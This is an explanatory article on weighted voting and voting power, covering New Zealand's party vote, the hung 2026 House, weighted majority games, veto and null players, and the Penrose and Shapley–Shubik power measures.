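# Weighted voting and voting power: how groups' seat shares shape collective decisions

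## How some parliaments count votes by party group

In weighted voting, some voters cast more votes than others. Shareholders vote this way, usually with one vote per share, and so do the member countries of the International Monetary Fund, whose votes rise with the money they subscribe. Most parliaments come close to weighted voting in practice. Each member has one vote, but members of the same party tend to vote together, so a party with 40 seats behaves much like a single voter with 40 votes. The study of voting power, which belongs partly to game theory and partly to political science, deals with how much such a voter can affect the result and why that influence can differ widely from its share of the votes.

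A few parliaments count votes by party group. In New Zealand's House of Representatives, one person announces the number of votes for a whole party, and a clerk adds up the numbers. The House elected in November 2026 has seven parties and no obvious majority, so small differences in these numbers matter a good deal.

### The party vote in New Zealand

The Speaker, who chairs the House, first puts each question to a voice vote. Members call out "Aye" or "No", and the Speaker states which side has won. Any member present may then call for a further vote, which is a party vote unless the Speaker treats the subject as a conscience issue. A clerk reads out the names of the parties, largest first. When a party is named, its whip, the member who manages its attendance and discipline, stands and says how many votes the party casts and which way. *When MPs go with their gut* (2018), an explainer from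 New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, gives 55 votes opposed from National and 46 in favour from Labour as typical answers in that year's House. Once every party has answered, the Speaker declares the result.

All this takes about a minute. The Clerk of the House told Canadian MPs in 2016 that a traditional division, in which members walk through lobbies and tellers count them, takes about ten minutes (*Evidence of meeting #22 for Procedure and House Affairs*, openparliament.ca). The MPs were startled to learn that the full New Zealand parliament can vote with one member of each party in the room.

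The same Clerk, David Wilson, set out the detailed rules in written evidence to a UK Parliament committee in 2018. They are part of the Standing Orders, the House's rules of procedure, and the party vote is Standing Order 143 in the 2017 edition. That number may have changed since. The House altered its rules in 2023 for the parliament elected that year (RNZ, 2023), and RNZ (2025) described the start of its next three-yearly review.

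A whip can cast votes for party members anywhere in the parliamentary precincts, including those in their offices. The whip can also cast proxy votes for absent members, up to 25 percent of the party's membership, rounded up. A party of 40 can have ten members away and still cast 40 votes, but with twelve away it casts only 38. Members on parliamentary business elsewhere count as present, and those absent with the Speaker's permission (to care for an infant, for instance) do not count toward the limit. The limit does not apply during a state of national emergency. A party of five or fewer members can vote by proxy with no one in the chamber, so long as one of its members is in the precincts or has the Speaker's permission to be away.

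Nobody has to publish a list of where each member was during a vote. The House trusts the whips' counts, and in the openparliament.ca transcript the Clerk could recall only one occasion when a whip had cast more votes than the party was entitled to. The party noticed the error first and had its total reduced by one.

A party may also divide its votes in a split-party vote, where the whip announces more than one number, say 30 for and 16 against, and gives the clerk a list of the names on each side. A member who disagrees with an otherwise united party can vote separately after the parties have voted, in person or by proxy, though RNZ describes such open dissent as very rare.

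If the two sides are equal, the proposal fails. The Speaker votes as an ordinary member of a party and has no casting vote to break the tie. When a result is very close, Standing Order 144 of the 2017 rules lets the Speaker hold a personal vote, in which members are counted one by one, if that might make a material difference. But this procedure had never been used when Wilson wrote, and Speakers had consistently held that closeness alone was not a sufficient reason to use it.

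Personal votes are for conscience issues, such as assisted dying or same-sex marriage, on which parties usually let members decide for themselves. Bells ring for seven minutes, staff lock the doors, and members go to the right for Aye, to the left for No, or to the centre to abstain. Whips have no general authority over proxies in personal votes, and an absent member must sign a proxy over to a named colleague. Any number of members may do so. Wilson counted dozens of personal votes and thousands of party votes over a three-year parliament. According to RNZ (2023), a party sometimes decides to vote as one even on conscience issues, and during the Covid pandemic whips compiled and declared the totals for personal votes as well.

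### The Dutch model and other parliaments

New Zealand adopted the party vote in 1996, when it moved from single-member districts to mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). Under MMP, each voter has one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, and the party votes largely determine how many seats each party gets. Until then, absent members relied on pairing, an informal agreement that a member on the other side would also not vote. According to NZHistory's *How the House works*, the arrival of many parties made pairing unworkable. A pair needs two members who reliably vote on opposite sides, but with six or seven parties, opponents on one bill may be allies on the next. After the change, members walked through the lobbies only for personal votes, according to *Growing discontent* in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia.

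The House took the idea of collective voting from the Netherlands. In the Tweede Kamer, the 150-seat Dutch lower house, members usually vote by show of hands. Those present raise a hand for their group, and the chair counts all of the group's seats, even if some of its members are absent. The chair then announces the result by naming the groups in favour. Any member can instead demand a roll call, in which members answer individually and only those present count. The two methods can give different results on a close vote, because absences reduce a group's weight only in a roll call.

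The parliament of the Australian state of Queensland has used party voting since February 2014, in a form that keeps much more of the old division procedure. According to the parliament's factsheet *Making decisions in the Chamber*, bells ring for four minutes before the doors close. Members of the government and official opposition parties then count as voting with their party unless they have told their whip otherwise. Members of minor parties and independents sign a tally sheet. Whips may report only the votes of members who are in the chamber, and everyone in the chamber must vote, so a party's total depends on its attendance as well as its seats. The Speaker has a casting vote in a tie, unlike the New Zealand Speaker. The factsheet lists Victoria's Legislative Assembly as another house that uses party voting.

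The European Parliament counts votes by party group in its Conference of Presidents, which consists of the Parliament's President and the chairs of the political groups. The Conference organises the Parliament's business and tries to decide by consensus. When consensus fails, the chairs vote, and each chair has as many votes as their group has members. In the plenary, members vote individually.

Of these four procedures, the Dutch show of hands and the Conference of Presidents come closest to pure weighted voting, because attendance does not change a group's total. New Zealand's procedure is nearly as close, because a party's total drops only when more than a quarter of its members are away from the precincts, and a whip can usually prevent that.

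### The New Zealand House elected in 2026

New Zealand held its general election on 7 November 2026, and the Electoral Commission published the official count on 27 November. The seat numbers below are from a report that day, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026).

| Party | Seats | Seat share | Position in the previous parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | 30.8% | Government |
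| Labour | 36 | 27.7% | Opposition |
| Greens | 17 | 13.1% | Opposition |
| ACT | 13 | 10.0% | Government |
| New Zealand First | 12 | 9.2% | Government |
| Opportunity | 7 | 5.4% | Neither |
| Te Pāti Māori | 5 | 3.8% | Opposition |
| Total | 130 | 100% | |

A majority in New Zealand's parliament takes 66 seats, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand election produces hung parliament, neither bloc wins majority* (2026). The three parties of the outgoing government have 65. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori have 58, and would also have 65 with Opportunity's seven. MacManus described Opportunity as "in the driver's seat", but its influence depends on whom the other parties are willing to work with.

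The parties' seat shares differ slightly from their vote shares. Labour won 29.88 percent of the party vote and National 28.35 percent, yet National has four more seats. The House normally has 120 members, but this one has ten more because two parties won more local districts (electorates) than their party vote entitled them to. National won six extra and Te Pāti Māori won four. By law, parties keep these overhang seats and the House grows by the same number.

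These ten seats change who can pass a bill. In a 120-seat House where each party held the seats it was entitled to, National would have 34 seats, Te Pāti Māori would have one, and a majority would be 61. The outgoing government parties would have 59 seats, while Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and Opportunity would together have 61. MacManus is therefore right that the left cannot form a government even with Opportunity's support, but this is because of the overhang, not the party vote.

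National asked for judicial recounts in two electorates it had narrowly lost to Labour. Both ended on 5 December, and neither changed the winner. Labour held Wairarapa by 71 votes, and its lead in Hamilton East grew from 173 votes to 189, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand's Labor Party retains Wairarapa, Hamilton East seats after recounts* (2026). The table was therefore still correct on 6 December 2026. If National had won Hamilton East, the outgoing government could have carried on without Opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand's Labour wins second recount in setback for National* (2026). Labour would still have had 36 seats, because its party vote entitles it to that many and a seat from its list would have replaced the lost electorate. National would have gone up to 41 seats and the House to 131. A majority would still have required 66 seats, the number National, ACT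 and New Zealand First would then have held together.

### The rule as a formula

A *group* is a party or other body of members whose votes the clerks count together. In a *bloc vote*, a group casts all its votes the same way. A group's *weight* is the number of votes it casts, which here equals its number of seats. Its *seat share* is its number of seats divided by the total number of seats in the assembly. The *quota* is the total weight a proposal needs to pass.

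A *coalition* is any set of groups that vote yes. The term is broader here than in news reports, where it means parties that have agreed to govern together. If National and Labour both supported a road safety bill, they would form a coalition for that vote, even without an agreement. A *winning coalition* is one whose total weight reaches the quota.

Write wᵢ for the weight of group i, q for the quota and S for the coalition. The proposal passes if

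Σ wᵢ ≥ q, where the sum runs over every group i in S.

For a simple majority in a House of 130, q is 66, the smallest whole number above half.

If National, ACT and New Zealand First vote for a bill and everyone else votes against it, the coalition's weight is 40 + 13 + 12 = 65, one short of the 66 needed. The vote is tied at 65 to 65, and the bill fails. If Opportunity joins them, the weight rises to 72 and the bill passes by 72 to 58. A bill backed by Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and Opportunity would also fail at 65 to 65 if the other three parties opposed it. Each set of parties can block a change to the law but needs help from the other to make one. In Queensland the Speaker's casting vote would break both ties.

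The fixed quota of 66 is a simplification. Under the New Zealand rule, a proposal needs more than half of the votes cast for or against it. Abstentions are not counted, so the threshold is 66 only when all 130 votes go to one side or the other. If Te Pāti Māori abstained on the first bill above, the threshold would fall to 63 and the government parties would win by 65 to 60. If Opportunity abstained instead, they would win by 65 to 58. A party can thus let a bill through without voting for it, which matters when its supporters would dislike an open alliance.

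Attendance can have the same effect. Labour has 36 members and so may cast nine proxy votes. If ten of its members were away from the precincts, and none of the exceptions applied, its whip could announce only 35 votes, and the bill would pass by 65 to 64. If instead one National member voted against the bill, the tie would become a defeat by 64 to 66. In most parliaments such details hardly matter, because the government has more votes than it needs. For most purposes it is reasonable to ignore them, give each group a weight equal to its seats and keep the quota fixed.

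Counting votes by party group can give groups of very different sizes the same power to pass a proposal. In an assembly where three groups hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the seats, and a proposal needs more than half to pass, no group can pass anything alone. Any two groups can, because even the two smallest have 52 percent together. The group with 15 percent therefore needs one partner, and either of the others will do. The same is true of the group with 48 percent, although it has more than three times as many seats.

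## Weighted majority games: who can win with whom

In the assembly whose three groups hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the seats, a proposal passes if at least two groups support it. This rule is enough to work out the result of any vote from how each group voted, without knowing the seat shares. Game theorists therefore start from the list of coalitions that can win, and treat seats as one way of producing such a list.

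### The game behind the weights

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced this approach in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book that founded game theory. Lloyd Shapley gave a general definition of a *simple game* in 1962. Each coalition in such a game either wins or loses, and the set of winning coalitions must meet three conditions. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) state these conditions in terms of votes in *A Priori Voting Power*. A proposal passes if everyone supports it, it fails if everyone opposes it, and gaining a supporter never makes a passing proposal fail.

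A *weighted majority game* is a simple game defined by a set of weights and a quota. It is usually written with the quota first, as [q; w₁, w₂, …, wₙ]. The New Zealand House elected in 2026 is [66; 40, 36, 17, 13, 12, 7, 5], with the parties listed from largest to smallest.

Many sets of weights can give the same game. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, lists three for the assembly with 48, 37 and 15 percent:

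- [50.1; 48, 37, 15]
- [50; 49, 48, 2]
- [2; 1, 1, 1]

With the second set of weights, the two smaller groups have 48 + 2 = 50 votes, which meets the quota, while the largest has 49 and fails alone. With the third, each group has one vote and a proposal needs two. In every case, the winning coalitions are any two groups or all three. A group with 2 votes out of 99 can therefore do exactly what a group with 49 can do. Weights matter only in determining which coalitions meet the quota, so even large changes to them leave the game unchanged if no coalition crosses the quota.

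The New Zealand House also has the same winning coalitions as a smaller game, [21; 11, 10, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2]. A 40-member parliament with those party sizes would therefore pass and reject the same bills if the parties took the same sides.

A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves. Adding members never makes a winning coalition lose, so a coalition wins exactly when it contains a minimal winning coalition, and a list of the minimal ones is enough to describe the game. New Zealand's seven parties can form 128 coalitions, counting the empty one. Of these, 62 win, but only 11 of those are minimal.

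| Minimal winning coalition | Seats |
|---|---|
| National, Labour | 76 |
| National, Greens, ACT | 70 |
| National, Greens, New Zealand First | 69 |
| National, Greens, Opportunity, Te Pāti Māori | 69 |
| National, ACT, New Zealand First, and either Opportunity or Te Pāti Māori | 72 or 70 |
| Labour, Greens, ACT | 66 |
| Labour, Greens, New Zealand First, and either Opportunity or Te Pāti Māori | 72 or 70 |
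| Labour, ACT, New Zealand First, and either Opportunity or Te Pāti Māori | 68 or 66 |

Opportunity has seven seats and Te Pāti Māori five, but they have the same position in this game because each can complete a majority wherever the other can. ACT and New Zealand First are one seat apart, yet their positions differ because Labour and the Greens reach 66 seats with ACT but only 65 with New Zealand First.

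In 1958 the mathematician John Isbell proposed a general way to make such comparisons. One group is at least as "desirable" as another if it can replace the other in any winning coalition that it doesn't already belong to, and the coalition still wins. In any weighted game, this test ranks all the groups, with possible ties. In the New Zealand House the ranking follows the order of seats, except that Opportunity and Te Pāti Māori tie for last place.

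The game doesn't account for what the parties want. By seat count alone, Te Pāti Māori could keep the outgoing government in office as well as Opportunity could. But Te Pāti Māori was in opposition to that government, while Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, had said before the final count that she would negotiate first with the largest party, which is National, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

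### Null players, veto players and dictators

A group is *decisive* in a vote if changing its own vote would change the result. A *null player* is never decisive, however the others vote. Any group with no votes is a null player, but a group with votes can be one too.

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome under the main voting rule of the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], so a proposal needed 12 votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. For Luxembourg to be decisive, the other countries voting yes would need exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because all their weights were even. A proposal passed if all three large countries supported it, or if two of them did along with both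 Belgium and the Netherlands, however Luxembourg voted.

The game [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0] has the same winning coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover remark that it would be silly in practice to give a member a weight of zero, but the Council's rule had the same effect. A slightly different quota would have given Luxembourg some influence. With a quota of 13, the three large countries would have needed one more vote, which Luxembourg could have supplied. With a quota of 11, Luxembourg could have completed a majority with two large countries and Belgium. Luxembourg gained some influence in 1973, when three new members joined and the Community changed the weights, even though its share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent.

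A *veto player* belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing can pass without it. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are the standard example. A resolution needs nine yes votes from the 15 members, and a no vote from any permanent member defeats it. The rule has no explicit weights, but Napel shows that it is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each of the other ten members one, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members have 35 votes together, so they need any four of the others. Without one permanent member, the other 14 countries have only 4 × 7 + 10 = 38 votes. Seven is the smallest whole number that works. With six votes each, the quota would be 34, and four permanent members could reach it with the ten others.

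As Napel points out, this version leaves out abstentions, which matter in practice. A permanent member can abstain without vetoing a resolution, but in a game with only yes and no votes, an abstention has to count as one or the other.

A *dictator* is a party that can win alone and without which all the others together lose. Under simple majority rule, any party with more than half the seats is a dictator. In [51; 51, 48, 1], the first party is a dictator and the other two are null players, even though one of them has 48 seats. The term describes only the voting arithmetic, so it applies to an ordinary single-party majority government whose members always vote together.

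The minimal winning coalitions determine all three roles. A null player is in none of them, a veto player is in all of them, and a dictator forms the only one by itself. The New Zealand House has none of the three, because every party is in at least one row of the table and no party is in every row.

### When both sides win, or neither does

A simple game is *proper* if the two sides of a vote can never both be winning coalitions. Any quota above half the total weight ensures this. Some parliamentary rules have lower quotas, and Napel gives the example of setting up a commission of inquiry. If 33 votes were enough to do that in New Zealand, National could start an inquiry that all the other parties opposed, and together they could start one that National opposed. This does little harm with inquiries, but if ordinary laws had such a low quota, one side could pass a bill and the other could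 immediately repeal it.

A game is *strong* if at least one side of every vote is a winning coalition. The New Zealand game is proper but not strong. Seven parties can be divided into two sides in 64 ways, and in 62 of them one side has at least the 66 seats needed to win. The other two divisions are 65–65 ties. One is between the outgoing government's three parties and the other four. The other is between Labour, the Greens and New Zealand First on one side and National, ACT, Opportunity and Te Pāti Māori on the other.

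Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, call a coalition *blocking* if it cannot pass anything but can stop the other side from doing so. The New Zealand House has four blocking coalitions, which are both sides of each of the two ties.

A simple majority rule with an odd number of seats always gives a strong game, because a tie is impossible if everyone votes. If National had won Hamilton East, the House would have had 131 seats, and both ties would have become wins for the side that included National.

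Higher quotas create many more blocking coalitions. In 2014 the Greek parliament needed 180 of its 300 votes to elect a president, so any 121 members could block a candidate. The governing parties had a majority but not 180 votes. The opposition blocked their candidate in December, and the constitution then required parliament to be dissolved and a general election to be held, which brought a different government to power. For this kind of vote, the power to pass a proposal has to be measured separately from the power to block it.

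### Rules that no weights can reproduce

Every set of weights with a quota gives a simple game, but some simple games do not come from any weights. In 1956, Isbell was already working on how to tell which simple games come from weights.

Napel's example has six voters in three pairs: A and B, C and D, E and F. A proposal passes if both members of at least one pair support it, so the coalitions AB and CDEF both win. If AB trades B to CDEF for C and E, the resulting coalitions, ACE and BDF, both lose because neither contains a complete pair.

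No weights could produce this result. Suppose that they did, with a quota of q, and write w(S) for the total weight of coalition S. The two original coalitions win, so

w(AB) + w(CDEF) ≥ 2q.

The two new ones lose, so

w(ACE) + w(BDF) < 2q.

But both sums equal the total weight of the same six voters, so one cannot be below 2q while the other is at least 2q.

This game is not proper, since AB and CDEF are opposite sides of the same vote and both win. But the argument also applies to proper games, including some real ones. Napel mentions the federal legislative process in the United States, where a bill normally needs the House, the Senate and the President. Two coalitions that each consist of the President and a bare majority of each chamber can each pass a bill. If a representative who is only in the first coalition trades places with a senator who is only in the second, the first loses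 its majority in the House and the second loses its majority in the Senate, so neither can pass a bill. The rules for voting in the Council of the European Union and for amending Canada's constitution cannot be represented by weights either. Both require a certain number of states or provinces and also a certain share of the population, and a surplus on one count cannot make up for a shortage on the other.

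A weighted game never allows a trade like this, however many coalitions take part. Alan Taylor and William Zwicker proved the converse in 1992: if no trade can turn a set of winning coalitions into losing ones, the game has weights. Checking trades between two coalitions is not enough, since Einy and Haimanko (2026), in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, cite a nine-voter game that passes this check but has no weights. A known general test for six voters considers trades among up to 1,512 coalitions, with repetitions allowed.

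Einy and Haimanko ask how close to weighted such games can be. They scale the weights to add up to 1 and choose them to minimize the amount by which the heaviest losing coalition outweighs the lightest winning one. In Napel's example the smallest possible gap is 1/6, because the lightest of the three pairs wins with at most 1/3 of the weight, while the coalition of the heavier member from each pair loses with at least 1/2. Equal weights give a gap of exactly 1/6.

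Their main theorem applies to games that have no trades between two coalitions. If the voters fall into d classes of interchangeable members, and the smallest class has m members, the gap is at most (log₂ d + 2)/m. For example, with four classes of at least 100 voters each, weights can be chosen so that no losing coalition outweighs a winning one by more than 4 percent of the total. The proportion of coalitions that the weights misclassify also shrinks as the classes grow, if the number of classes stays bounded.

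This helps with large bodies that have many similar voters, but not with the US Congress or the other two-part rules, which allow trades between two coalitions. It also helps little with parliaments that vote by party, because a party is often the only member of its class, and when m is 1 the bound is at least 2, which is more than the total weight. In a single chamber that adds up seats, however, the seat counts are already the weights.

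### How close a parliament is to a different game

In a 100-seat assembly with three parties, [51; 50, 49, 1], the largest party needs a partner to win, and it can choose either of the others. It is a veto player, because the other two together have only 50 seats. The party with 49 seats and the party with one therefore have identical roles. If the largest party gains a seat from either of them, it has 51 and becomes a dictator. If it instead loses a seat to the smallest, the game becomes [51; 49, 49, 2], in which any two parties can win and all three have identical roles.

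No other kinds of game are possible with three parties and a simple majority. There are 4,851 ways to divide 100 seats among three named parties so that each has at least one. In 3,528 of them one party has a majority, in 1,176 any two parties can win together, and in 147 one party has exactly half. Moving one seat from one party to another usually leaves the game unchanged, though a few such moves change it completely.

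The number of different games grows quickly with the number of parties, so political scientists have looked for a coarser way to sort them. *The basic arithmetic of legislative decisions* (Laver and Benoit, 2015) divides all possible seat distributions into five classes, based on which of the three largest parties can form a majority together.

| Who can win among the three largest parties | Example |
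|---|---|
| The largest alone | [51; 51, 48, 1] |
| Any two | [50.1; 48, 37, 15] |
| The largest with either of the others, but not those two together | Greece, June 2012: 129, 71 and 33 of 300 seats |
| Only the largest with the second largest | New Zealand, 2026: 40, 36 and 17 of 130 seats |
| No two | Netherlands, 2025: 26, 26 and 22 of 150 seats |

Every parliament belongs to exactly one class. The first and second largest parties together have at least as many seats as the first and third, which have at least as many as the second and third. It is therefore enough to check how many of these pairs have a majority.

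Laver and Benoit classified the parliaments of postwar Europe and found many so close to a boundary between classes that chance events in an election could easily have moved them across it. They also found that the classes differed in how long parties took to form a government, what kind of coalition they formed and how stable it was.

Greece crossed one of these boundaries in 2012. In the May election New Democracy won 108 seats, the left-wing party SYRIZA 52 and the centre-left PASOK 41. New Democracy and PASOK were willing to govern together, but with 149 seats they were two short of a majority. Talks with a smaller party, DIMAR, failed, and the country voted again in June. This time New Democracy and PASOK had 162 seats. They brought DIMAR into the government anyway, and when it later left, they could carry on without it. Strong pressure at home and abroad for a stable government, which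 Koki and Leonardos describe, also helped the second round of talks succeed.

SYRIZA gained 19 seats between the two elections, but in the new parliament it was interchangeable with PASOK, which had fewer than half SYRIZA's seats. Either party could give New Democracy a majority, and any majority without New Democracy needed both. Koki and Leonardos therefore found that the two parties had equal voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of it.

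The five classes are less informative about New Zealand because they depend only on the three largest parties, while the outgoing government's majority also depended on ACT and New Zealand First, the fourth and fifth largest. On election night the government appeared to have a majority of two, according to Reuters, but it is one seat short now that officials have counted the special votes, which include those cast overseas or outside a voter's own electorate. The classification does not reflect this change. National and the Greens together have 57 seats, nine short of the majority that would put the House in the class above, so by this standard the House is not close to a boundary.

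## Weighted sums: when influence equals seat share and when it does not

In a yes-or-no vote, seats matter only because they determine which coalitions reach the quota. If a parliament instead averaged its parties' positions, weighted by seats, every seat would have the same effect on the result, and a party's influence would equal its seat share. The gap between seats and influence comes from comparing the total with a threshold. It is wide in some assemblies and almost absent in others.

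### Mean, quota and median

Suppose three parties with 48, 37 and 15 percent of the seats must decide what percentage of public transport costs the government should pay. The largest party wants 0 percent, the second largest wants 100 percent and the smallest wants 40 percent. Let xᵢ be party i's position and let its weight wᵢ be its seat share, so that the weights add up to 1.

The *weighted mean* multiplies each position by the party's weight and adds the results:

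Σ wᵢxᵢ = 0.48 × 0 + 0.37 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 43.

A parliamentary vote settles one yes-or-no question at a time by comparing a weighted sum with a quota q. Let vᵢ be 1 if party i, with weight wᵢ, votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The proposal passes if Σ wᵢvᵢ ≥ q. If the question is whether the government should pay at least 45 percent, only the second-largest party votes yes, and the proposal fails with 37 percent support.

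The *weighted median* is the position m for which the parties that want m or less hold at least half the seats, and so do the parties that want m or more. Here it is 40, since the parties at 0 and 40 have 63 percent of the seats and those at 40 and 100 have 52 percent. When the seats split evenly, as in New Zealand's 65–65 ties, more than one position can meet this definition.

Under simple majority rule, no other position can beat the median if each party prefers the position closer to its own. Napel explains that the median party and all those above it form a majority against any lower position, and the median party and all those below it form one against any higher position. The mean can lose. In a vote between the mean, 43, and the median, 40, the parties at 0 and 40 would choose 40 by 63 percent to 37.

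The three rules can be related through 100 hypothetical votes on whether the government should pay at least 1 percent, at least 2 percent and so on up to 100 percent. The first 40 proposals each get 52 percent support, and the other 60 get 37 percent. The median is 40 percent, the highest level that wins a majority. The mean is 43 percent, the average support across all 100 votes (0.4 × 52 + 0.6 × 37). A proposal with 52 percent support therefore counts the same toward the median as one with 90 percent, but less toward the mean.

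### Influence as a change in the result

Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, define a party's influence as how much the result would change if that party alone acted differently. For small changes in the party's position xᵢ, this is the derivative of the result with respect to xᵢ. Under the weighted mean it is wᵢ, whatever the other parties want. Under the median it is 1 for the party at the median and 0 for everyone else. In a yes-or-no vote, it is the difference between the result when party i votes yes and the result when it votes no, which is 1 if the party is decisive and 0 if it is not.

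| Change in position | Weighted mean | Vote on "at least 45 percent" | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | Fails | 40 |
| Largest party moves from 0 to 10 | 47.8 | Fails | 40 |
| Second-largest party moves from 100 to 90 | 39.3 | Fails | 40 |
| Smallest party moves from 40 to 50 | 44.5 | Passes | 50 |

A 10-point move by the smallest party changes the mean by 1.5 points and the median by 10 points. The same move by the largest party changes the mean by 4.8 points but does not change the median.

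Larger moves can change which party is the median. If the largest party moved from 0 to 60, it would pass the smallest and become the median. With the other parties' positions fixed, the largest party could move the median anywhere from 40 to 100, the second-largest anywhere from 0 to 40, and the smallest anywhere from 0 to 100. Under the mean, a move across the whole scale would shift the result by 48 points for the largest party, 37 for the second-largest and 15 for the smallest, in exact proportion to their seats.

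The smallest party influences the median because it sits between the other two. Napel and Widgrén measure influence before positions are known by averaging over the positions that players might take. If every order of the three parties from lowest to highest is equally likely, each party is the median a third of the time. This chance of being pivotal is the party's Shapley–Shubik index. The parties' influence over the mean is still 48, 37 and 15 percent after averaging.

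This definition separates influence from getting one's way. In the example, the smallest party is 3 points from the mean, closer than either of the others, although it has the least influence on the result. Napel and Widgrén criticize an index that Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues proposed in 1999 for mixing up the two, because it ranks players by their average distance from the result. They imagine a group of boys who vote each afternoon on what to do, with a leader who makes the proposals and whose little brother comes along but has no vote. Since the little brother often agrees with the leader, he is happier with the outcome on average than the boys who vote, and he would score higher on the index.

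A member's influence on the result can even be greater than 1. In another of their examples, a chair makes a single offer to five members and needs four votes, and if the offer fails, the level stays at 0. A member who wants 20 will accept anything up to 40, because 40 is as far from 20 as 0 is. If the chair wants 60 and 20 is the second-lowest position among the members, the chair offers 40. If that member's position rises to 21, the offer rises to 42, but a small change in what the chair wants has no effect. If the chair wanted only 30, it would get 30, and small changes in the members' positions would have no effect.

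Averaging also lets a party gain by exaggerating, which may help to explain why parliaments don't set policy this way. The smallest party in the transport example could get the 40 percent it wants by claiming to want 20, since 37 + 0.15 × 20 = 40. Under the median it already gets 40, and neither of the other two parties can improve its own result by misstating its position.

### What the threshold does to the sum

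The weighted sum in a yes-or-no vote is linear: a party that switches from no to yes adds wᵢ to it, however the others vote. Suppose that each party votes yes or no with equal probability and independently of the others. A single vote vᵢ then has a variance of 1/4, and the variance of the sum is

Var(Σ wᵢvᵢ) = ¼ Σ wᵢ².

Each party contributes to this variance in proportion to its squared weight. The squares of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15 are 0.2304, 0.1369 and 0.0225, so the three parties account for 59, 35 and 6 percent of the variance. By this standard, the smallest party's influence is less than its 15 percent share of the seats.

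Under simple majority, however, all three parties are decisive equally often. A party is decisive if the others' yes votes fall short of a majority by no more than its own weight. The table lists the four equally likely totals the other two parties can produce.

| Party's weight | Possible yes totals of the other two | Decisive if the total is | Totals in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0, 15, 37, 52 | above 2, up to 50 | 15, 37 |
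| 37 | 0, 15, 48, 63 | above 13, up to 50 | 15, 48 |
| 15 | 0, 37, 48, 85 | above 35, up to 50 | 37, 48 |

The largest party's range is more than three times as wide as the smallest party's, but each range contains two of the four possible totals, so every party is decisive with probability 1/2. The extra width doesn't make the largest party decisive more often because no possible total falls in it.

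The threshold also makes the effect of one vote depend on the others. Each of the three parties' votes, taken alone, accounts for a quarter of the variance in whether the proposal passes. The remaining quarter comes from how the votes combine, which adds nothing to the variance of the weighted sum.

### An approximation for many small groups

If the possible totals were spread evenly, a range twice as wide would contain twice as many of them, so a group's chance of being decisive would be proportional to its weight. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who pioneered the measurement of voting power, used a version of this idea in 1952 to derive an approximation for large assemblies.

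Let S be the total weight of the groups other than i that vote yes. If each votes yes or no at random, S has mean M = ½ Σ wⱼ and variance ¼ Σ wⱼ², where the sums run over every group except i. With the quota at half the total weight, q equals M + wᵢ/2, and group i is decisive if

M − wᵢ/2 ≤ S < M + wᵢ/2.

This range has width wᵢ and is centred on the mean of S. When there are many groups and none is large, S approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = ½√(Σ wⱼ²). The height of that curve at its centre is 1/(σ√(2π)). If the range is narrow compared with σ, the curve is almost flat across it, so the probability is roughly width times height:

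P(i is decisive) ≈ wᵢ √(2 / (π Σ wⱼ²)).

The square root is nearly the same for every group, so the probability is nearly proportional to wᵢ. Penrose included the group's own weight in the sum. *Power Measures in Large Weighted Voting Games* (Lindner, 2004) leaves it out, as the formula here does, which is slightly more accurate. For 101 members with one vote each, the formula gives 0.0798 and the exact value is 0.0796.

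The US Electoral College is a harder test because its weights are very uneven. Lindner (2008), in *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed*, treats each state as a bloc with the votes it had after the 2000 census. California had 55 of the 538 votes, or 10.2 percent, and 11.4 percent of the total voting power on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which is based on how often a voter is decisive. The states with three votes each had 0.56 percent of the votes and 0.55 percent of the power. Weight is a good guide to relative power in this case, though the largest state has somewhat more power than its share of votes.

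The approximation is less accurate for California's chance of being decisive. In a version of the model where each state abstains a third of the time, the formula gives 63 percent for California, compared with an exact figure of 57 percent. For the smallest states, it gives 2.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent. California's range is so wide that the normal curve is noticeably lower at the edges than at the centre, but the formula uses the height at the centre throughout. The game theorist Guillermo Owen used the area under the curve instead and got closer to the exact values for the Electoral College, as Lindner acknowledges.

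### When power converges to weight

Penrose's formula implies a limit theorem. As more voters join an assembly under simple majority rule, and the existing voters keep their weights, the ratio of any two voters' chances of being decisive should approach the ratio of their weights. The chances shrink toward zero, so the theorem concerns only relative power. Penrose sketched an argument for the theorem but did not prove it, and the conditions he gave were too weak.

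He required each voter's share of the total weight to become negligible. Otherwise, as Napel points out, one voter could keep 51 percent of the weight and remain a dictator no matter how many others joined.

A large voter's influence can be out of proportion to its share of the votes even when it has no majority. If a few shareholders have sizeable stakes and very many have tiny ones and vote at random, the tiny ones split almost exactly in half. Napel notes that one can then leave them out and reduce the quota by half their combined weight. Suppose two shareholders have 10 and 6 percent of the votes and the small ones have 84 percent. The small ones supply about 42 percent in favour, so a proposal needs roughly 8 percent more to reach a majority. The shareholder with 10 percent can supply that alone and the one with 6 percent cannot, so on these assumptions the first decides nearly every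 vote and the second almost none.

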